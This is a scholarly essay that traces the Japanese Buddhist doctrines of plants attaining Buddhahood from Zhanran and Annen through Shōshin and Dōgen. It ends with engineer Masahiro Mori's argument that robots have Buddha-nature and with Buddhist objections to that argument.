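# Grasses, trees and robots: the Japanese Buddhist doctrines behind the claim that machines have Buddha-nature

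## How Tendai and Shingon came to teach that grasses and trees attain Buddhahood

Some Japanese Buddhists and some scholars of Japan hold that robots can have Buddha-nature, a claim best known from the engineer Masahiro Mori. They trace it to two older teachings. The first is that grasses and trees attain Buddhahood (*sōmoku jōbutsu*), a doctrine that Tendai and Shingon monks developed from the ninth century on. The second is the thirteenth-century Zen master Dōgen's reading of a line of scripture as "all existents are Buddha-nature".

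Buddhahood (*jōbutsu*, "becoming a buddha") is full awakening, the goal of practice in Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that took hold in East Asia. On the standard account, only sentient beings (*ujō*) can reach it. Sentient beings have minds, and therefore cravings and intentions. Their intentional acts, or karma, cause them to be reborn repeatedly in six realms, from the hells to the heavens, and awakening releases them from this cycle. Insentient things (*hijō* or *mujō*), such as plants, stones and tiles, have no mind, so they are never reborn and have no cycle to be released from.

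Plants were a borderline case in the earliest Indian Buddhist texts, according to Meyers (2024), *On the (In)sentience and Buddha-Nature of Plants*. One old list of living beings begins with grasses and trees, and the monastic rules forbid injuring them. Later Indian Buddhists classed plants as insentient, apparently for consistency and not because anyone had studied plants more closely. Their Jain rivals held that plants feel. Buddhists answered that plants move automatically, and they compared the mimosa, whose leaves curl when touched, to a hair curling in a flame.

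Buddha-nature (*busshō*) is usually understood as what makes a being able to become a buddha. The key text is the Nirvana Sutra, a Mahayana scripture that Chinese Buddhists knew in more than one version. In an early version, *icchantikas*, people without faith, could not attain awakening. The monk Daosheng (360–434) objected, and in the fifth century a version appeared stating that all sentient beings have Buddha-nature. This includes only people and animals. Another passage in the sutra gives walls, tiles and stones as examples of what is not Buddha-nature.

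### Zhanran and the environment of a buddha

The historian Fumihiko Sueki points out in *The Buddhahood of Plants and Trees* (Dharma World, 2018) that China had no concept of a sentient being before Buddhism arrived. From the sixth century, Chinese monks argued over whether Buddha-nature might extend beyond sentient beings. Jizang (549–623) granted that grasses and trees have it from the standpoint of ultimate truth, but added that at the everyday level they have no minds and therefore no delusion to awaken from.

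Zhanran (711–782), a patriarch of Tiantai, the Chinese school from which Tendai descends, went further in his *Diamond Scalpel Treatise*. Waka Shirato (白士), in *草木成仏説について* ("On the Doctrine That Grasses and Trees Attain Buddhahood"), explains that Zhanran took the passage on walls and tiles as a provisional teaching about insentient things. Zhanran's own argument starts from the premise that nothing exists apart from mind, which would mean that sentient and insentient things cannot be two separate kinds. A person's own existence (*shōhō*) and surroundings (*ehō*) both come from past karma. The surroundings depend on the person, and they become a buddha's realm when the person awakens.

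On Zhanran's account, when a monk who meditates beneath a maple becomes a buddha, the maple attains Buddhahood as part of that buddha's world. The maple does not practise, and it cannot attain Buddhahood on its own.

### The questions sent to China

Saichō (767–822), the founder of Tendai, brought Tiantai teachings to Japan, where monks did not immediately understand all of them. They wrote down their questions, which repeatedly concerned plants, and sent them with travellers to Chinese masters. The masters' answers survive in collections called the *Tōketsu*, or "Tang decisions".

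In the 830s or 840s Enchō, the head of the Tendai school, sent thirty questions. In the seventeenth, he asked what followed from Zhanran's premise that Buddha-nature pervades everything. Sentient beings resolve to seek awakening (*hosshin*), train for it (*shugyō*) and become buddhas, so should insentient things not do the same? Guangxiu, a master on Mount Tiantai, said yes, because when one being aspires all aspire, and when one attains all attain. Another Japanese monk, Tokuen, asked more bluntly which grass or tree practises the six perfections, the virtues that a future buddha cultivates. Zongying, at a temple in the capital, replied that looking for such a plant was like expecting fruit from the flowers that diseased eyes see in the sky. When a third monk, Kōjō, asked for a passage of scripture that states the doctrine, Zongying told him to go by the meaning and to read the *Diamond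 Scalpel*.

Annen (born 841), the Tendai scholar who did most to build the Japanese doctrine, found this exasperating. He wrote that the Japanese had asked whether plants individually aspire, practise and awaken, and that the Chinese master's response "does not answer this question". Sueki's article in Dharma World treats all the Chinese replies as restatements of Zhanran, but Shirato examines each one and notes that Annen exempted Guangxiu from the complaint. Even Guangxiu, though, had argued that everything awakens together, not that a particular tree awakens by itself.

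Tendai monks in Japan had not settled the matter either. At a debate in 863 on Mount Hiei, the school's headquarters, one monk proposed that mindless plants aspire to buddhahood and attain it by themselves. Another replied that they attain it only as part of the environment, and the judges left the point undecided. The abbot, Ennin, warned that denying the plants' own aspiration meant losing the school's teaching. Six years later, a lecturer revived the dispute by granting that plants have Buddha-nature in full but denying that they practise.

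### Annen's plants practise for themselves

Annen reviewed all of this in his *Private Notes* on the Buddhahood of grasses and trees, compiled between 869 and 885, and concluded that plants themselves aspire, practise and awaken. He reasoned that the boundary between sentient and insentient is less sharp than it looks. In his view, sentient beings have a heart-mind (Sanskrit *hṛdaya*) beneath their ordinary mind. They share this heart-mind with grasses and trees, and it is what attains Buddhahood. He also drew on a principle that Saichō had brought back from China, which held that plants too may have minds because nothing exists outside mind.

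Annen shared Zhanran's premise that the maple is not separate from mind. Zhanran had concluded that the maple awakens along with the monk, but Annen reasoned that it can do what minds do, so its own path to Buddhahood does not depend on the monk's.

It is much less clear what the maple does. A shared heart-mind gives some reason to think the tree is not cut off from awakening, but it does not show that this particular tree makes any resolution. Annen seems to have noticed this problem. He broke off the *Private Notes* before explaining how plants practise, by which time he was already looking for an explanation in esoteric Buddhism.

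### Kūkai's cosmic buddha

Esoteric Buddhism teaches through mantras, ritual hand gestures and visualisation, and its great Japanese exponent was Kūkai (774–835), the founder of Shingon. Kūkai's account of plants starts with Dainichi, the Great Sun Buddha, who is central to his thought. Dainichi is the *dharmakāya*, the cosmic body of a buddha, which earlier Buddhists had described as formless and beyond words. Parkes (2017), in *Kūkai and Dōgen as Exemplars of Ecological Engagement*, shows how Kūkai identified this body with the actual world. It is made up of six elements: earth, water, fire, wind, space and awareness. Plants consist of these elements, so they are Dainichi's body and can be called buddha just as they are.

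Kūkai also held that Dainichi preaches constantly through the sounds and shapes of the world, including the wind in the maple's leaves. Dainichi preaches for his own enjoyment, but a student can learn to follow the sermon by chanting mantras, forming ritual gestures and meditating. The observer therefore needs to change, since the ordinary eye sees a coarse tree and it takes a trained "buddha-eye" to see what the tree has always been.

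In a short treatise on the syllable *hūṃ*, Kūkai compared plants without Buddhahood to waves without wetness. Shirato reads the comparison as an attack on scholars of the Hossō school, who denied that mindless things have Buddha-nature in any sense that leads to awakening. Kūkai used the claim about plants to reassure people, arguing in a nearby line that if even plants attain Buddhahood, sentient beings surely can.

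None of this requires the maple to practise anything, but later Shingon scholars went further. In a handbook of doctrinal debate, Yūkai (1345–1416) first asks whether insentient plants themselves aspire, practise and become buddhas, and answers that they do.

### Annen's second argument

Annen wrote about plants again in 885, in the *Bodaishingishō*, a work on the aspiration to awakening. He claimed that only esoteric Buddhism teaches that plants practise for themselves. As one proof, he cited a line from the Mahāvairocana Sutra in which the buddha known in Japan as Dainichi pervades sentient beings and insentient things, and the syllable *A* is the "first life".

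Annen argued mainly from the idea of suchness (*shinnyo*), reality as it truly is. Chinese commentators on an influential treatise, the *Awakening of Faith*, had distinguished suchness as an unchanging principle from suchness as it responds to conditions and appears in particular things. They thought this conditioned suchness underlay the world, whereas Annen said the world is simply the activity of conditioned suchness. On this view, a deluded monk and a maple are both forms of suchness, so if the monk can become a buddha, no difference in kind prevents the maple from becoming one too.

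In Dharma World, Sueki raises the worry that this seems to reduce everything to one principle, whereas the *Private Notes* had insisted on each plant's own practice. He replies that for Annen, conditioned suchness also accounts for variety. It unfolds as many different things, each with its own value, so a tree need not become like a human being to have value. This reply seems right, but while it shows that a maple would attain Buddhahood as a maple, it doesn't show that the maple has resolved to seek it.

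McMullen (2023), in *Generative Buddhahood*, describes an esoteric Tendai theory of how plants become buddhas that doesn't depend on their being sentient. The theory combines the Vimalakīrti Sutra's account of how buddha lands come into being with the saving power of mantra. The arising of a buddha land conditions everything in it to become a buddha, including plants and trees, sentient beings, and insentient objects. For Zhanran, the courtyard's awakening follows the monk's, whereas in this theory the origin of the land already sets both on course to become buddhas.

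### Original enlightenment and the tree that has nothing to attain

The next step came from medieval Tendai teachings known as original enlightenment (*hongaku*). Stone, in *Tendai Hongaku Thought and Kamakura Buddhism*, traces the term to the *Awakening of Faith*, where it means the potential for enlightenment in beings who are not yet enlightened, as distinct from the enlightenment they acquire by realising that potential. Kūkai was the first Japanese Buddhist to work with the idea. Medieval Tendai writers went further and taught that all things are already awakened as they are. Tamura (1984), in *Critique of Original Awakening Thought in Shōshin and Dōgen*, quotes an illustrative saying from this literature: "Flowers bloom, this is abiding; petals scatter, this too is abiding."

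An essay on how grasses and trees aspire, practise and attain Buddhahood applies the idea to Annen's unfinished problem. Tradition ascribes the essay to the Tendai abbot Ryōgen (912–985), but it may date from the eleventh century. It holds that a plant's arising, abiding, changing and perishing are its aspiration, practice and nirvana. On this view, the maple practises by coming up, standing in the courtyard, turning red and eventually dying. Anyone can watch this happen, and no hidden mental act lies behind it.

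This account answers the question of what a plant does, but then it is hard to say what the word "practice" adds to "growth", because a maple, unlike a monk, could never neglect its practice.

The *Thirty-four-item Report* (*Sanjūshika no kotogaki*) drops the word. It is traditionally but wrongly attributed to the scholar Genshin (942–1017). Sueki (1995), in *Two Seemingly Contradictory Aspects of the Teaching of Innate Enlightenment*, dates it to the late twelfth or early thirteenth century, while Tamura prefers a date around 1250 or later. The unknown author first sets out the usual Tendai view, that plants attain Buddhahood because subject and environment are not two, and calls it commonplace. He then gives his own view, that "grasses and trees do not realize Buddhahood".

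He argues that plants belong to the environment, which never shrinks. If a plant turned into a buddha, the environment would lose a plant, so plants do not turn into buddhas. Nor, he says, do the dwellers in hell or any other beings turn into something else. Sueki calls this a principle of self-consistency, by which each thing is eternally itself and nothing else. A maple is a maple, complete with all its merits. Tamura takes the denial to mean that plants already are buddhas and so cannot become them. On either reading, the maple no longer needs the monk, as it did for Zhanran, or its own training, as it did for Annen.

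The author did not hold to this throughout. Elsewhere in the *Report* he places awakening at the moment when a person first hears and understands the Buddhist teaching, a condition that is very easy for a human being to meet but that a tree could not meet.

### Tiles, tools and temples

The historian of religions Fabio Rambelli has stressed that the Japanese phrase "grasses and trees" commonly stood for insentient things in general, including man-made objects. Chinese writers usually took tiles and stones as their example of the insentient, and Japanese writers preferred plants, but the category stayed the same. Some of the arguments all but require this broad reading. If Dainichi's body is everything there is, then it includes temples, ritual implements and ordinary manufactured goods, and Parkes asks whether Kūkai would have to revere plutonium waste as well. Suchness also takes the form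 of a roof tile just as it takes the form of a maple. The argument in the essay attributed to Ryōgen is harder to apply to objects because a tile does not grow, although somebody makes it and it lasts, weathers and breaks.

### Shōshin's objections

Shōshin, the most thorough medieval critic of the teaching that plants attain Buddhahood, was himself a Tendai monk. He was born around 1130 and finished his main work in 1207. Nobuhiko Kobayashi (小林) sets out Shōshin's case against the teaching in *證眞の日本オーソドクシー批判* ("Shōshin's Critique of Japanese Orthodoxy").

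Shōshin first objected that no scripture teaches that grasses and trees attain Buddhahood. Even Zhanran, he wrote, argued only that insentient things have Buddha-nature, not that they aspire and practise. Defenders of the doctrine often quoted a sutra on the state between death and rebirth, in which all grasses, trees and lands become buddhas when one buddha awakens. Shōshin answered that if this were true, everything would have awakened already and only the realm of the buddhas would exist. The surviving sutra of that title does not contain the quoted passage. Shirato thinks the passage may come from a lost version, while Kobayashi considers the sutra a Chinese forgery and accuses Annen of reading into it what he wanted to find.

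The philosophical objections are harder to answer. A plant cannot become a sentient being while it lives, and since it has no karma, it cannot be reborn as one after it dies. If it has no mind, it cannot practise. If it has a mind, it should not be called insentient. If its mind is very faint, it would struggle to attain Buddhahood, which is hard even for beings with clear minds. Having Buddha-nature is not enough, because sentient beings begin to practise when they hear the teaching, and plants cannot hear. If Buddha-nature worked without the teaching, people would become buddhas automatically. And if a buddha's power alone could bring a tree to Buddhahood, it could do the same for the *icchantikas*.

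The objection that a maple with a mind is sentient would hardly have troubled Annen, since he had argued that the boundary between sentient and insentient was unsound. The history of the Indian debate supports him, because early Buddhists had left plants on the border and the firm line that Shōshin defended was drawn later. But this reply turns Annen's thesis into one about how far mind extends, and he would then have to give the same account of a tile. He could also say that plants are prompted from outside. In one sutra that he cited, the bodhisattva Mañjuśrī says that mindless trees could take on a buddha's form and preach, and Annen inferred that plants can aspire to enlightenment by depending on another's mind. Shōshin's comparison with the *icchantikas* is weaker than it looks here, because Tendai expected even them to become buddhas eventually. But Shōshin was objecting to Buddhahood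 without effort, and on that point his argument seems stronger, since Annen needed plants to practise and never described one doing so.

Shōshin attacked original enlightenment more generally on the same ground. He held that awakening is present in beings as a principle and that practice has to make it actual. To skip practice, in his view, is to believe in results without causes. Tamura raises an old difficulty for Shōshin's side. If buddhas and ordinary beings are really separate, practice may narrow the distance forever without closing it. This point supports the *Report* more than it supports Annen, who held that plants do practise.

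Kobayashi presents Shōshin as almost the only Japanese of his age who understood Buddhism, a judgement that measures Buddhism by the Indian system. Shōshin may also have been less isolated than this suggests. He himself reported that recent scholars rejected the idea that plants themselves practise, and Shirato finds the same report in works by Genshin, some two centuries earlier. These scholars accepted that plants attain Buddhahood and rejected only Annen's stronger claim. The doctrine still flourished, and a fourteenth-century Tendai debate manual calls it the school's ultimate teaching. The broader question of why anyone should practise if all beings are already awakened was still unresolved on Mount Hiei when Dōgen became a monk there, a few years after Shōshin finished his book.

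## Dōgen's reading of "all existents are Buddha-nature"

Dōgen (1200–1253) trained as a Tendai monk on Mount Hiei, went to China in 1223, and returned to found the Japanese Sōtō school of Zen. His main work is the *Shōbōgenzō* ("Treasury of the True Dharma Eye"), a collection of essays that mostly comment on sayings of Chinese Zen masters.

According to a traditional biography, Dōgen was fourteen when he began to ask why every buddha had to train for awakening if all beings have Buddha-nature from the start. In *The Buddha-nature in Dogen's Shobogenzo*, Kodera (1977) reads the chapter *Busshō* ("Buddha-nature") as Dōgen's mature answer. Dōgen presented it in 1241 to his followers at a monastery south of Kyoto. Carl Bielefeldt and colleagues translate it as *Buddha Nature* in the Soto Zen Text Project's *Treasury of the True Dharma Eye* (2023), with notes on Dōgen's many plays on Chinese grammar.

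### The sutra phrase, word by word

The chapter opens with a line from the Nirvana Sutra, *issai shujō shitsu u busshō*. *Issai shujō* means "all living beings", *shitsu* is an adverb meaning "without exception", and *u* is the verb "have", with *busshō* as its object. Bielefeldt and colleagues give the ordinary sense as "all living beings in their entirety have buddha nature".

The word *u* can also mean "to exist", and philosophers used it as a noun for "being" or "beings". Dōgen joins it to the adverb before it to make a new noun, *shitsuu*, meaning "all existents" or "everything". This leaves the phrase without a verb, so he supplies "is" and reads it as "all existents are Buddha-nature". He adds that living beings are one part of this totality. Every scholar of his day would have recognised this as a misreading of the Chinese, and Dōgen presumably knew it was, since he rereads other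 quotations in the same way throughout the chapter.

Dōgen's reading treats Buddha-nature as what exists, not as something beings have, so neither a maple nor a monk contains it. It then makes no obvious sense to ask which beings have Buddha-nature or where inside them it lies.

Dōgen tries to rule out the idea that Buddha-nature is a cosmic substance of which all things are made. He writes that the "being" in "all existents" is neither the opposite of non-being nor an original being from which things emerge. He also rejects as false the view that the whole world is "my being." All existents, he says, are neither a hundred fragments nor a single strip of iron, Zen idioms for sheer plurality and sheer unity.

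The sutra line ends by saying that the Buddha abides always and "without change". Kodera holds that Dōgen reversed this part too, so that it affirms change. But Dōgen's comments on the line deal with its first half, and he argues for change elsewhere in the chapter, drawing on a different text.

### Neither a knower nor a seed

Dōgen thought that most Buddhists misunderstood Buddha-nature in one of two ways. Some took it for a permanent self that does our perceiving. He compares them to Śreṇika, a non-Buddhist in the Nirvana Sutra who believed in a constant self that fills all space. Dōgen replies that "buddha nature is not perception and comprehension", even though buddhas do perceive and know.

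He returns to the point near the end of the chapter with a story about a worm. A Chinese minister cuts it in two, sees both halves move, and asks a Zen master which half contains the Buddha-nature. The master tells him not to have deluded ideas and says that the elements of the body simply have not dispersed yet. Dōgen asks whether the worm was ever one thing, and suggests that the minister should have asked which half of a divided Buddha-nature contains the worm. He then rejects the idea that Buddha-nature is present or absent depending on whether something moves, is conscious or knows.

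Other Buddhists compared Buddha-nature to a seed that sprouts and bears fruit when watered by the rain of the teaching. This comparison makes Buddha-nature a potential in the ordinary sense, and it explains why one would practise. Dōgen replies that root, trunk, branches and leaves are all equally Buddha-nature. Kodera takes him to mean that no stage of the plant exists for the sake of a later one.

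Dōgen treats time in the same way. A Zen saying went, "If the time arrives, buddha nature appears." Some people concluded that study would not help before the right moment, so they could only wait. Dōgen rereads "if the time arrives" as "the time has already arrived". On his reading, there has never been a time that had not arrived, so there is nothing to wait for.

### "No Buddha-nature" and impermanence

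Dōgen is fonder of masters who denied that everything has Buddha-nature than of those who affirmed it. In one story Huineng, the future Sixth Ancestor of Chinese Zen, arrives from the far south to become a buddha, and the Fifth Ancestor tells him that southerners have no Buddha-nature. Dōgen reads "no Buddha-nature" (*mu-busshō*) as a single expression, not as a statement about what southerners lack, and says that hearing and speaking it is the direct path to becoming a buddha.

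Dōgen's reason, given in the same passage, is that beings do not possess Buddha-nature before they attain Buddhahood. He writes that "one is endowed with it after attaining buddhahood", and that Buddha-nature and Buddhahood always occur together. Later he ranks master Guishan's saying, "all living beings have no buddha nature", above the statement that they have it. He also quotes Guishan's teacher, who said that both statements slander Buddhism. Dōgen comments that this is no reason to stop making them.

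These remarks are hard to reconcile with "all existents are Buddha-nature". If everything already is Buddha-nature, it is unclear how anyone could come to be endowed with it later. Part of the answer is that Dōgen objects to the verb "have". He thinks a being doesn't own Buddha-nature now and won't acquire it later. The rest of the answer depends on his view of practice.

Dōgen also quotes Huineng's saying that "'Impermanence' is buddha nature", although the Nirvana Sutra associates Buddha-nature with permanence. He applies the saying to everything. The impermanence of grasses, trees, forests, and human bodies and minds is Buddha-nature, and even supreme awakening is impermanent. The maple's reddening and dying therefore do not point to something lasting underneath. The medieval Tendai essay attributed to Ryōgen had called the same changes the plant's aspiration and practice, whereas Dōgen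 here calls them Buddha-nature and does not describe the plant as practicing.

### Grasses, trees and lands as mind

In the passage closest to the older debate about plants, Dōgen comments on the master Qi'an's teaching that all living beings have Buddha-nature. Dōgen says that whatever has a mind is a living being, and that what has no mind is also a living being, "for living beings are mind". Grasses, trees and lands are mind, he continues, so they are living beings and therefore have Buddha-nature. He argues the same for the sun, moon and stars.

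The argument depends on the premise that everything is mind, which Dōgen does not defend here. Bielefeldt and colleagues trace this premise to a popular verse according to which the whole world is one mind, and mind, buddha and living beings do not differ. Zhanran and Annen had started from much the same premise.

In this passage Dōgen seems to drop the distinction between sentient and insentient, at least as a test for Buddha-nature. On its face, the passage keeps the rule that sentient beings have Buddha-nature and widens "sentient" to include even stars. But if everything is sentient, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and he has already denied that Buddha-nature is a matter of perceiving. He also goes on to say that Qi'an should drop the word "have", and reverses the sentence to say that all Buddha-natures have living beings. He gives no sign of thinking that a maple feels anything,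 and unlike Annen he does not conclude that it can aspire to awakening by itself.

### What the insentient preach

In *Mujō seppō* ("The Insentient Preach the Dharma"), a chapter from 1243, Dōgen discusses an exchange between a monk and the Chinese master Huizhong. *Dogen's Shobogenzo, Mujo-seppo, Part 1* (2011) contains Nishijima and Cross's version of the exchange. Huizhong admits that he does not hear the insentient preach. He says this is convenient, because if he did, he would be equal to the saints and the monk could not hear him. When the monk asks what living beings are like once they have heard, Huizhong answers, "At that time they are beyond living beings."

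Kūkai heard the cosmic buddha preaching in the wind, but Dōgen is scornful of anyone who thinks that rustling branches and falling blossoms are the preaching of the insentient, because then everybody would already have heard it. He also warns against simply equating "the insentient" with grasses, trees, tiles and pebbles. According to the introduction to Hubert Nearman's translation, *On the Dharma That Nonsentient Beings Express*, "nonsentient" covers whatever exists just as it is, including trees and stones but also people who have dropped the false self and are no longer slaves to their senses. On this reading, the chapter is partly about what a listener has to become, and it offers little support for the claim that stones have minds.

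Dōgen discusses manufactured things in *Hotsu mujōshin* ("Establishment of the Will to the Supreme" in the *Shōbōgenzō* translation by Nishijima and Cross, 2008), a chapter he gave in 1244, at about the time his community was preparing to build a new monastery. Some Buddhists looked down on making images and stupas, the monuments that hold relics, as worldly work in the realm of conditioned things, and thought true practice lay in stilling the mind. Dōgen answers that building a stupa or making a buddha image is itself the arousing of the mind that seeks awakening. He argues that the wood and stone are no more "conditioned" than the builder's own body, and that neither is outside suchness.

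This gives made objects a dignity that was uncertain in the Tendai arguments about plants. But the person who cuts the stone is the one who arouses the mind that seeks awakening, and Dōgen does not say that the finished stupa then seeks awakening itself.

### Why practice stays indispensable

Like the *Thirty-four-item Report*, a medieval Tendai text, Dōgen says that Buddha-nature is fully present now. The report concludes that plants have nothing to attain, but Dōgen demands practice, above all seated meditation, from everyone. In *Busshō* he tells his monks to work at the principle of Buddha-nature for twenty or thirty years.

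His explanation, in the early essay *Bendōwa*, is that practice and awakening are one thing. Meditation is awakening being carried out, whereas the seed theory implies that it produces awakening later. Even a beginner's sitting is therefore the whole of awakening, and a buddha never finishes practising. He says that the truth is abundantly present in everyone but does not appear without practice.

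Another chapter, *Genjōkōan*, illustrates this with a story. A master is fanning himself, and a monk asks why he bothers, since the nature of wind is constant and reaches everywhere. The master replies that the monk understands that wind is constant but not what it means for wind to reach everywhere. When the monk asks what it means, the master just keeps fanning.

The monk is asking the young Dōgen's question in another form, and the answer is that fanning is possible because air is everywhere, but it is still necessary. This also eases the earlier difficulty about Buddha-nature. It comes with Buddhahood because, like a breeze, it is present when somebody acts. A believer in original enlightenment could reply that a person who isn't fanning also expresses the way things are. Dōgen would reject this, but his claim that every existent is Buddha-nature makes it harder for him to say why.

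Dōgen also leaves unsettled whether the maple's role depends on someone meditating. In a passage of *Bendōwa* that Nishijima and Cross quote in their introduction, he writes that when one person sits in meditation for even a moment, "the whole of space becomes the state of realization". This resembles Zhanran's view that the courtyard awakens with the monk. In *Busshō*, however, the maple's impermanence is Buddha-nature whether or not anyone is meditating.

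### The dispute over original enlightenment

Scholars disagree about how far Dōgen departed from Tendai. Kodera reports that the historian Hajime Nakamura saw him as completing a Tendai tendency to treat the everyday world as absolute. Tendai monks had said that all things are the true aspect of reality. Dōgen reversed the sentence to say that the true aspect is all things, so there can be no other reality behind them. Kodera accepts this but adds that Dōgen aimed to restore the Buddha's teaching that nothing has a permanent self.

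In the 1980s Noriaki Hakamaya and Shirō Matsumoto, both then at the Sōtō school's Komazawa University, founded Critical Buddhism, a movement which holds that the doctrine of original enlightenment is not Buddhist. They took the Buddha's central teaching to be dependent origination, which means that things arise from causes, in time, with no eternal ground beneath them. Matsumoto argued that Buddha-nature is such a ground. He called doctrines of this type *dhātu-vāda*, the theory that a single real basis gives rise to the many things in the world.

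Matsumoto's case against *Busshō* is strong. He distinguished the theory that Buddha-nature lies inside beings from the theory that it is manifest as all things. Dōgen refutes the first, but "all existents are Buddha-nature" looks like a plain statement of the second. On this view, Dōgen keeps the eternal ground and extends it to grass and roof tiles.

Hakamaya also objected on moral grounds that if everything is already awakened as it stands, then so is every social arrangement, and no one has a reason to change it. He was aiming at the Sōtō school in particular. In 1979 one of its senior officials had denied at an international conference that Japan discriminated against the descendants of its outcaste groups, and the school afterwards had to examine its own record.

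Hakamaya's textual evidence is a set of twelve chapters that Dōgen wrote or revised late in life, separate from the larger collection of seventy-five that includes *Busshō*. Dōgen's disciple Ejō wrote in a note that Dōgen meant to rewrite the earlier chapters and bring the total to a hundred. Their constant themes in the twelve are karma, ordination and repentance. The two collections differ most clearly on an old tale about an abbot who was reborn as a fox for five hundred lives after saying that a person of great practice does not fall under cause and effect. In the earlier collection Dōgen refuses to call the abbot's answer simply wrong, but in the late chapter *Jinshin inga* ("Deep Faith in Cause and Effect") he condemns it as a denial of causality. Hakamaya concluded that Dōgen had changed his mind and that the twelve chapters are his real teaching.

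Another late chapter, *Hotsu bodaishin*, supports the critics better on plants than the fox story does. In it, Dōgen repeats an old Tiantai list of three kinds of mind, including the thinking mind and the *hṛdaya*, which he explains as the mind of grasses and trees. He says that one arouses the aspiration to awakening with the thinking mind, whereas Annen had based his case for plants on the *hṛdaya*.

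Defenders of Dōgen reply that Ejō's note describes a plan to revise the earlier chapters, not to disown them. They add that the late chapters may be simpler and stricter because Dōgen wrote them to train monks in the basics. Waddell and Abe, in *Shobogenzo Buddha-nature*, also note that the surviving version of *Busshō* differs considerably from the talk of 1241 and includes Dōgen's later changes. He kept the chapter's central claim when he revised it, though this would be stronger evidence for the defenders if the changes were known to postdate his supposed change of mind.

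Sallie King has answered the philosophical charge by arguing that Buddha-nature is a teaching about the possibility of practice, not about a substance. Peter Gregory has questioned whether the critics, who reject essences, should define Buddhism by an essence.

The critics seem right that Dōgen's view of causality hardened, and the fox chapters are hard to explain away. Their account of *Busshō* is less convincing. A ground in Matsumoto's sense must be more real than the things that arise from it, but Dōgen identifies Buddha-nature with the passing things themselves. Matsumoto could still ask what calling them "Buddha-nature" adds to calling them impermanent. Dōgen's answer would have to be practice, the subject on which his early and late chapters are closest.

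### Tiles and pebbles

At the end of *Busshō*, Dōgen says that Buddha-nature is "fences, walls, tiles, and pebbles", much the same things that the Nirvana Sutra had excluded from it.

A roof tile is therefore Buddha-nature, and so is every other object, whether made or grown. By the same reasoning, no object is Buddha-nature more than another, and a thing does not have to move or know anything to be Buddha-nature. Dōgen does not say that the tile has a Buddha-nature of its own, that it is aware, or that it will one day become a buddha. He also draws no rule from the claim about how to treat the tile, and his instructions in the chapter are all for the monks who were listening.

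## The argument that robots have Buddha-nature, and Buddhist objections to it

Dōgen counted roof tiles as Buddha-nature, and the engineer Masahiro Mori came to a similar view of robots. Mori, born in 1927, was a pioneer of Japanese robotics and founded the national robot contest for technical colleges. Outside Japan, people mostly know him for a short 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human. Borody (2013) describes how the concept of the uncanny valley spread from robotics to film and philosophy. Mori was also a lay Buddhist who practised Zen meditation. Kimura (2015) reports in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism* that Mori took up Buddhism because he had heard, as an engineering student, that engineers have no philosophy.

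### Mori's argument

Mori made his case in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). The magazine Tricycle adapted part of the book as *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?* (2023), which begins with a young man asking where in a person Buddha-nature is. Mori was not sure, and he could not remember ever putting any into a robot. He concluded all the same that robots have it. His reasoning has five steps:

1. All things have Buddha-nature, including rocks, trees and rivers as well as living beings.
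2. People are appearances that emptiness brings into being, or, as Mori also puts it, the Buddha created them.
3. Emptiness therefore also creates whatever people make.
4. Whatever emptiness creates shares in Buddha-nature.
5. People make robots, so robots share in Buddha-nature, as rocks and trees do.

If all things have Buddha-nature, then robots have it too, and the argument could stop there. Mori adds the steps about emptiness to answer people who think machines are an exception because humans made them.

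In Mahayana philosophy, emptiness usually means that nothing has a fixed nature of its own, because everything depends on causes and conditions. According to Kimura, Mori saw it as an active power that runs through the universe and shapes natural and artificial things alike. Mori compared it to electricity, which produces heat in one appliance and magnetism in another. On this view, the same power formed robots and animals, though they differ in complexity.

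Mori uses examples to answer the possible objection that people have wills and machines do not. A driver feels in command of a car, but must move their hands and feet in particular ways to make it go where they want, so the car also controls the driver. A thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets cold, but one could equally say that the room controls the thermostat. The thermostat, the heater and the air work as one unit. Mori also says he could build a robot that looks for a socket when its batteries run low. It would seem to act of its own free will, although he had given it its appetite, and he thinks he stands to the Buddha as this robot stands to him. He concludes that when a person operates a machine, "the buddhanature is operating the buddhanature".

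The thermostat is a good example of mutual dependence, since the heat and the switch affect each other. The car is a less convincing example because, although the driver has to adapt to the car, only the driver has a destination. Both examples support the idea that people and machines depend on each other, which is close to the usual meaning of emptiness. They give much less support to the idea that emptiness is a power that creates things.

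### What Mori took from Dōgen

Mori turned to Dōgen's chapter *Busshō* for help, but he did not quote it. He summarized it in a loose paraphrase of a lecture by Yuian Iwasawa.

The paraphrase is partly faithful to Dōgen. It denies that Buddha-nature is something like a heart or a liver, and Dōgen also refused to look for it inside a body. Like Dōgen, it extends Buddha-nature to things that do not feel. But it also says that all hairs "contain" Buddha-nature, whereas Dōgen wanted to get rid of the idea that things have or hold it. It describes Buddha-nature as a law that moves everything and as what everything "is made of", although Dōgen denied that there is an original being from which things emerge. Finally, it says that religious practice aims to recover Buddha-nature in its original state, whereas Dōgen held that practice is awakening in action and that there is no earlier state to recover.

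Dōgen's own claim would have supported Mori's argument at least as well as the paraphrase. If all existents are Buddha-nature, then so is a robot, whoever made it. Mori would only have had to give up the idea of a single force behind things. The Critical Buddhist Shirō Matsumoto objected to that idea, and his objection fits the paraphrase better than it fits Dōgen's *Busshō*.

Mori also says that the Buddha taught that "all things" have Buddha-nature, whereas the line in the Nirvana Sutra is about living beings. In *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-Nature, Ethics", 2020), the Buddhist scholar Shigeki Moro (師) traces Mori's claim to a broad reading of *shujō*, "living beings". Nikkyō Niwano, the founder of the lay Buddhist movement Risshō Kōsei-kai, held that strictly speaking the word includes plants and even lifeless things. Moro finds Niwano's influence in many parts of Mori's work and regards Mori's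 view as a development of modern Buddhism, not as the tradition's common teaching.

Unlike Dōgen, Mori derives a rule of conduct from these ideas. He says people should respect the Buddha-nature in other things, and that accidents and pollution are warnings that they have forgotten it in cars and other machines.

### Robots without defilements

Mori later made the stronger claim that nothing obscures a robot's Buddha-nature, because only humans have defilements (*bonnō*), the cravings, hatreds and delusions that keep beings from awakening. Kimura quotes a 2014 book in which Mori writes that a robot is awakened just as it is, without human confusion. Mori adds that giving a robot self-awareness would be needless meddling, since Buddhism teaches that there is no self.

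Moro quotes a story from Mori's 2018 book with Hiroko Kamide. An old monk who met Mori at a station in Nagano thought robots were the enemies of humanity, but seemed to change his mind when Mori told him that robots have no defilements. Mori's meditation teacher, Eizan Gotō, was surprised that the monk had not known this. Gotō said that objects show their Buddha-nature completely and that only people are lost. A reader of the Japanese question-and-answer site hasunoha raises a similar idea in *Is AI a Buddha*, asking whether a program with no attachments has already become a buddha.

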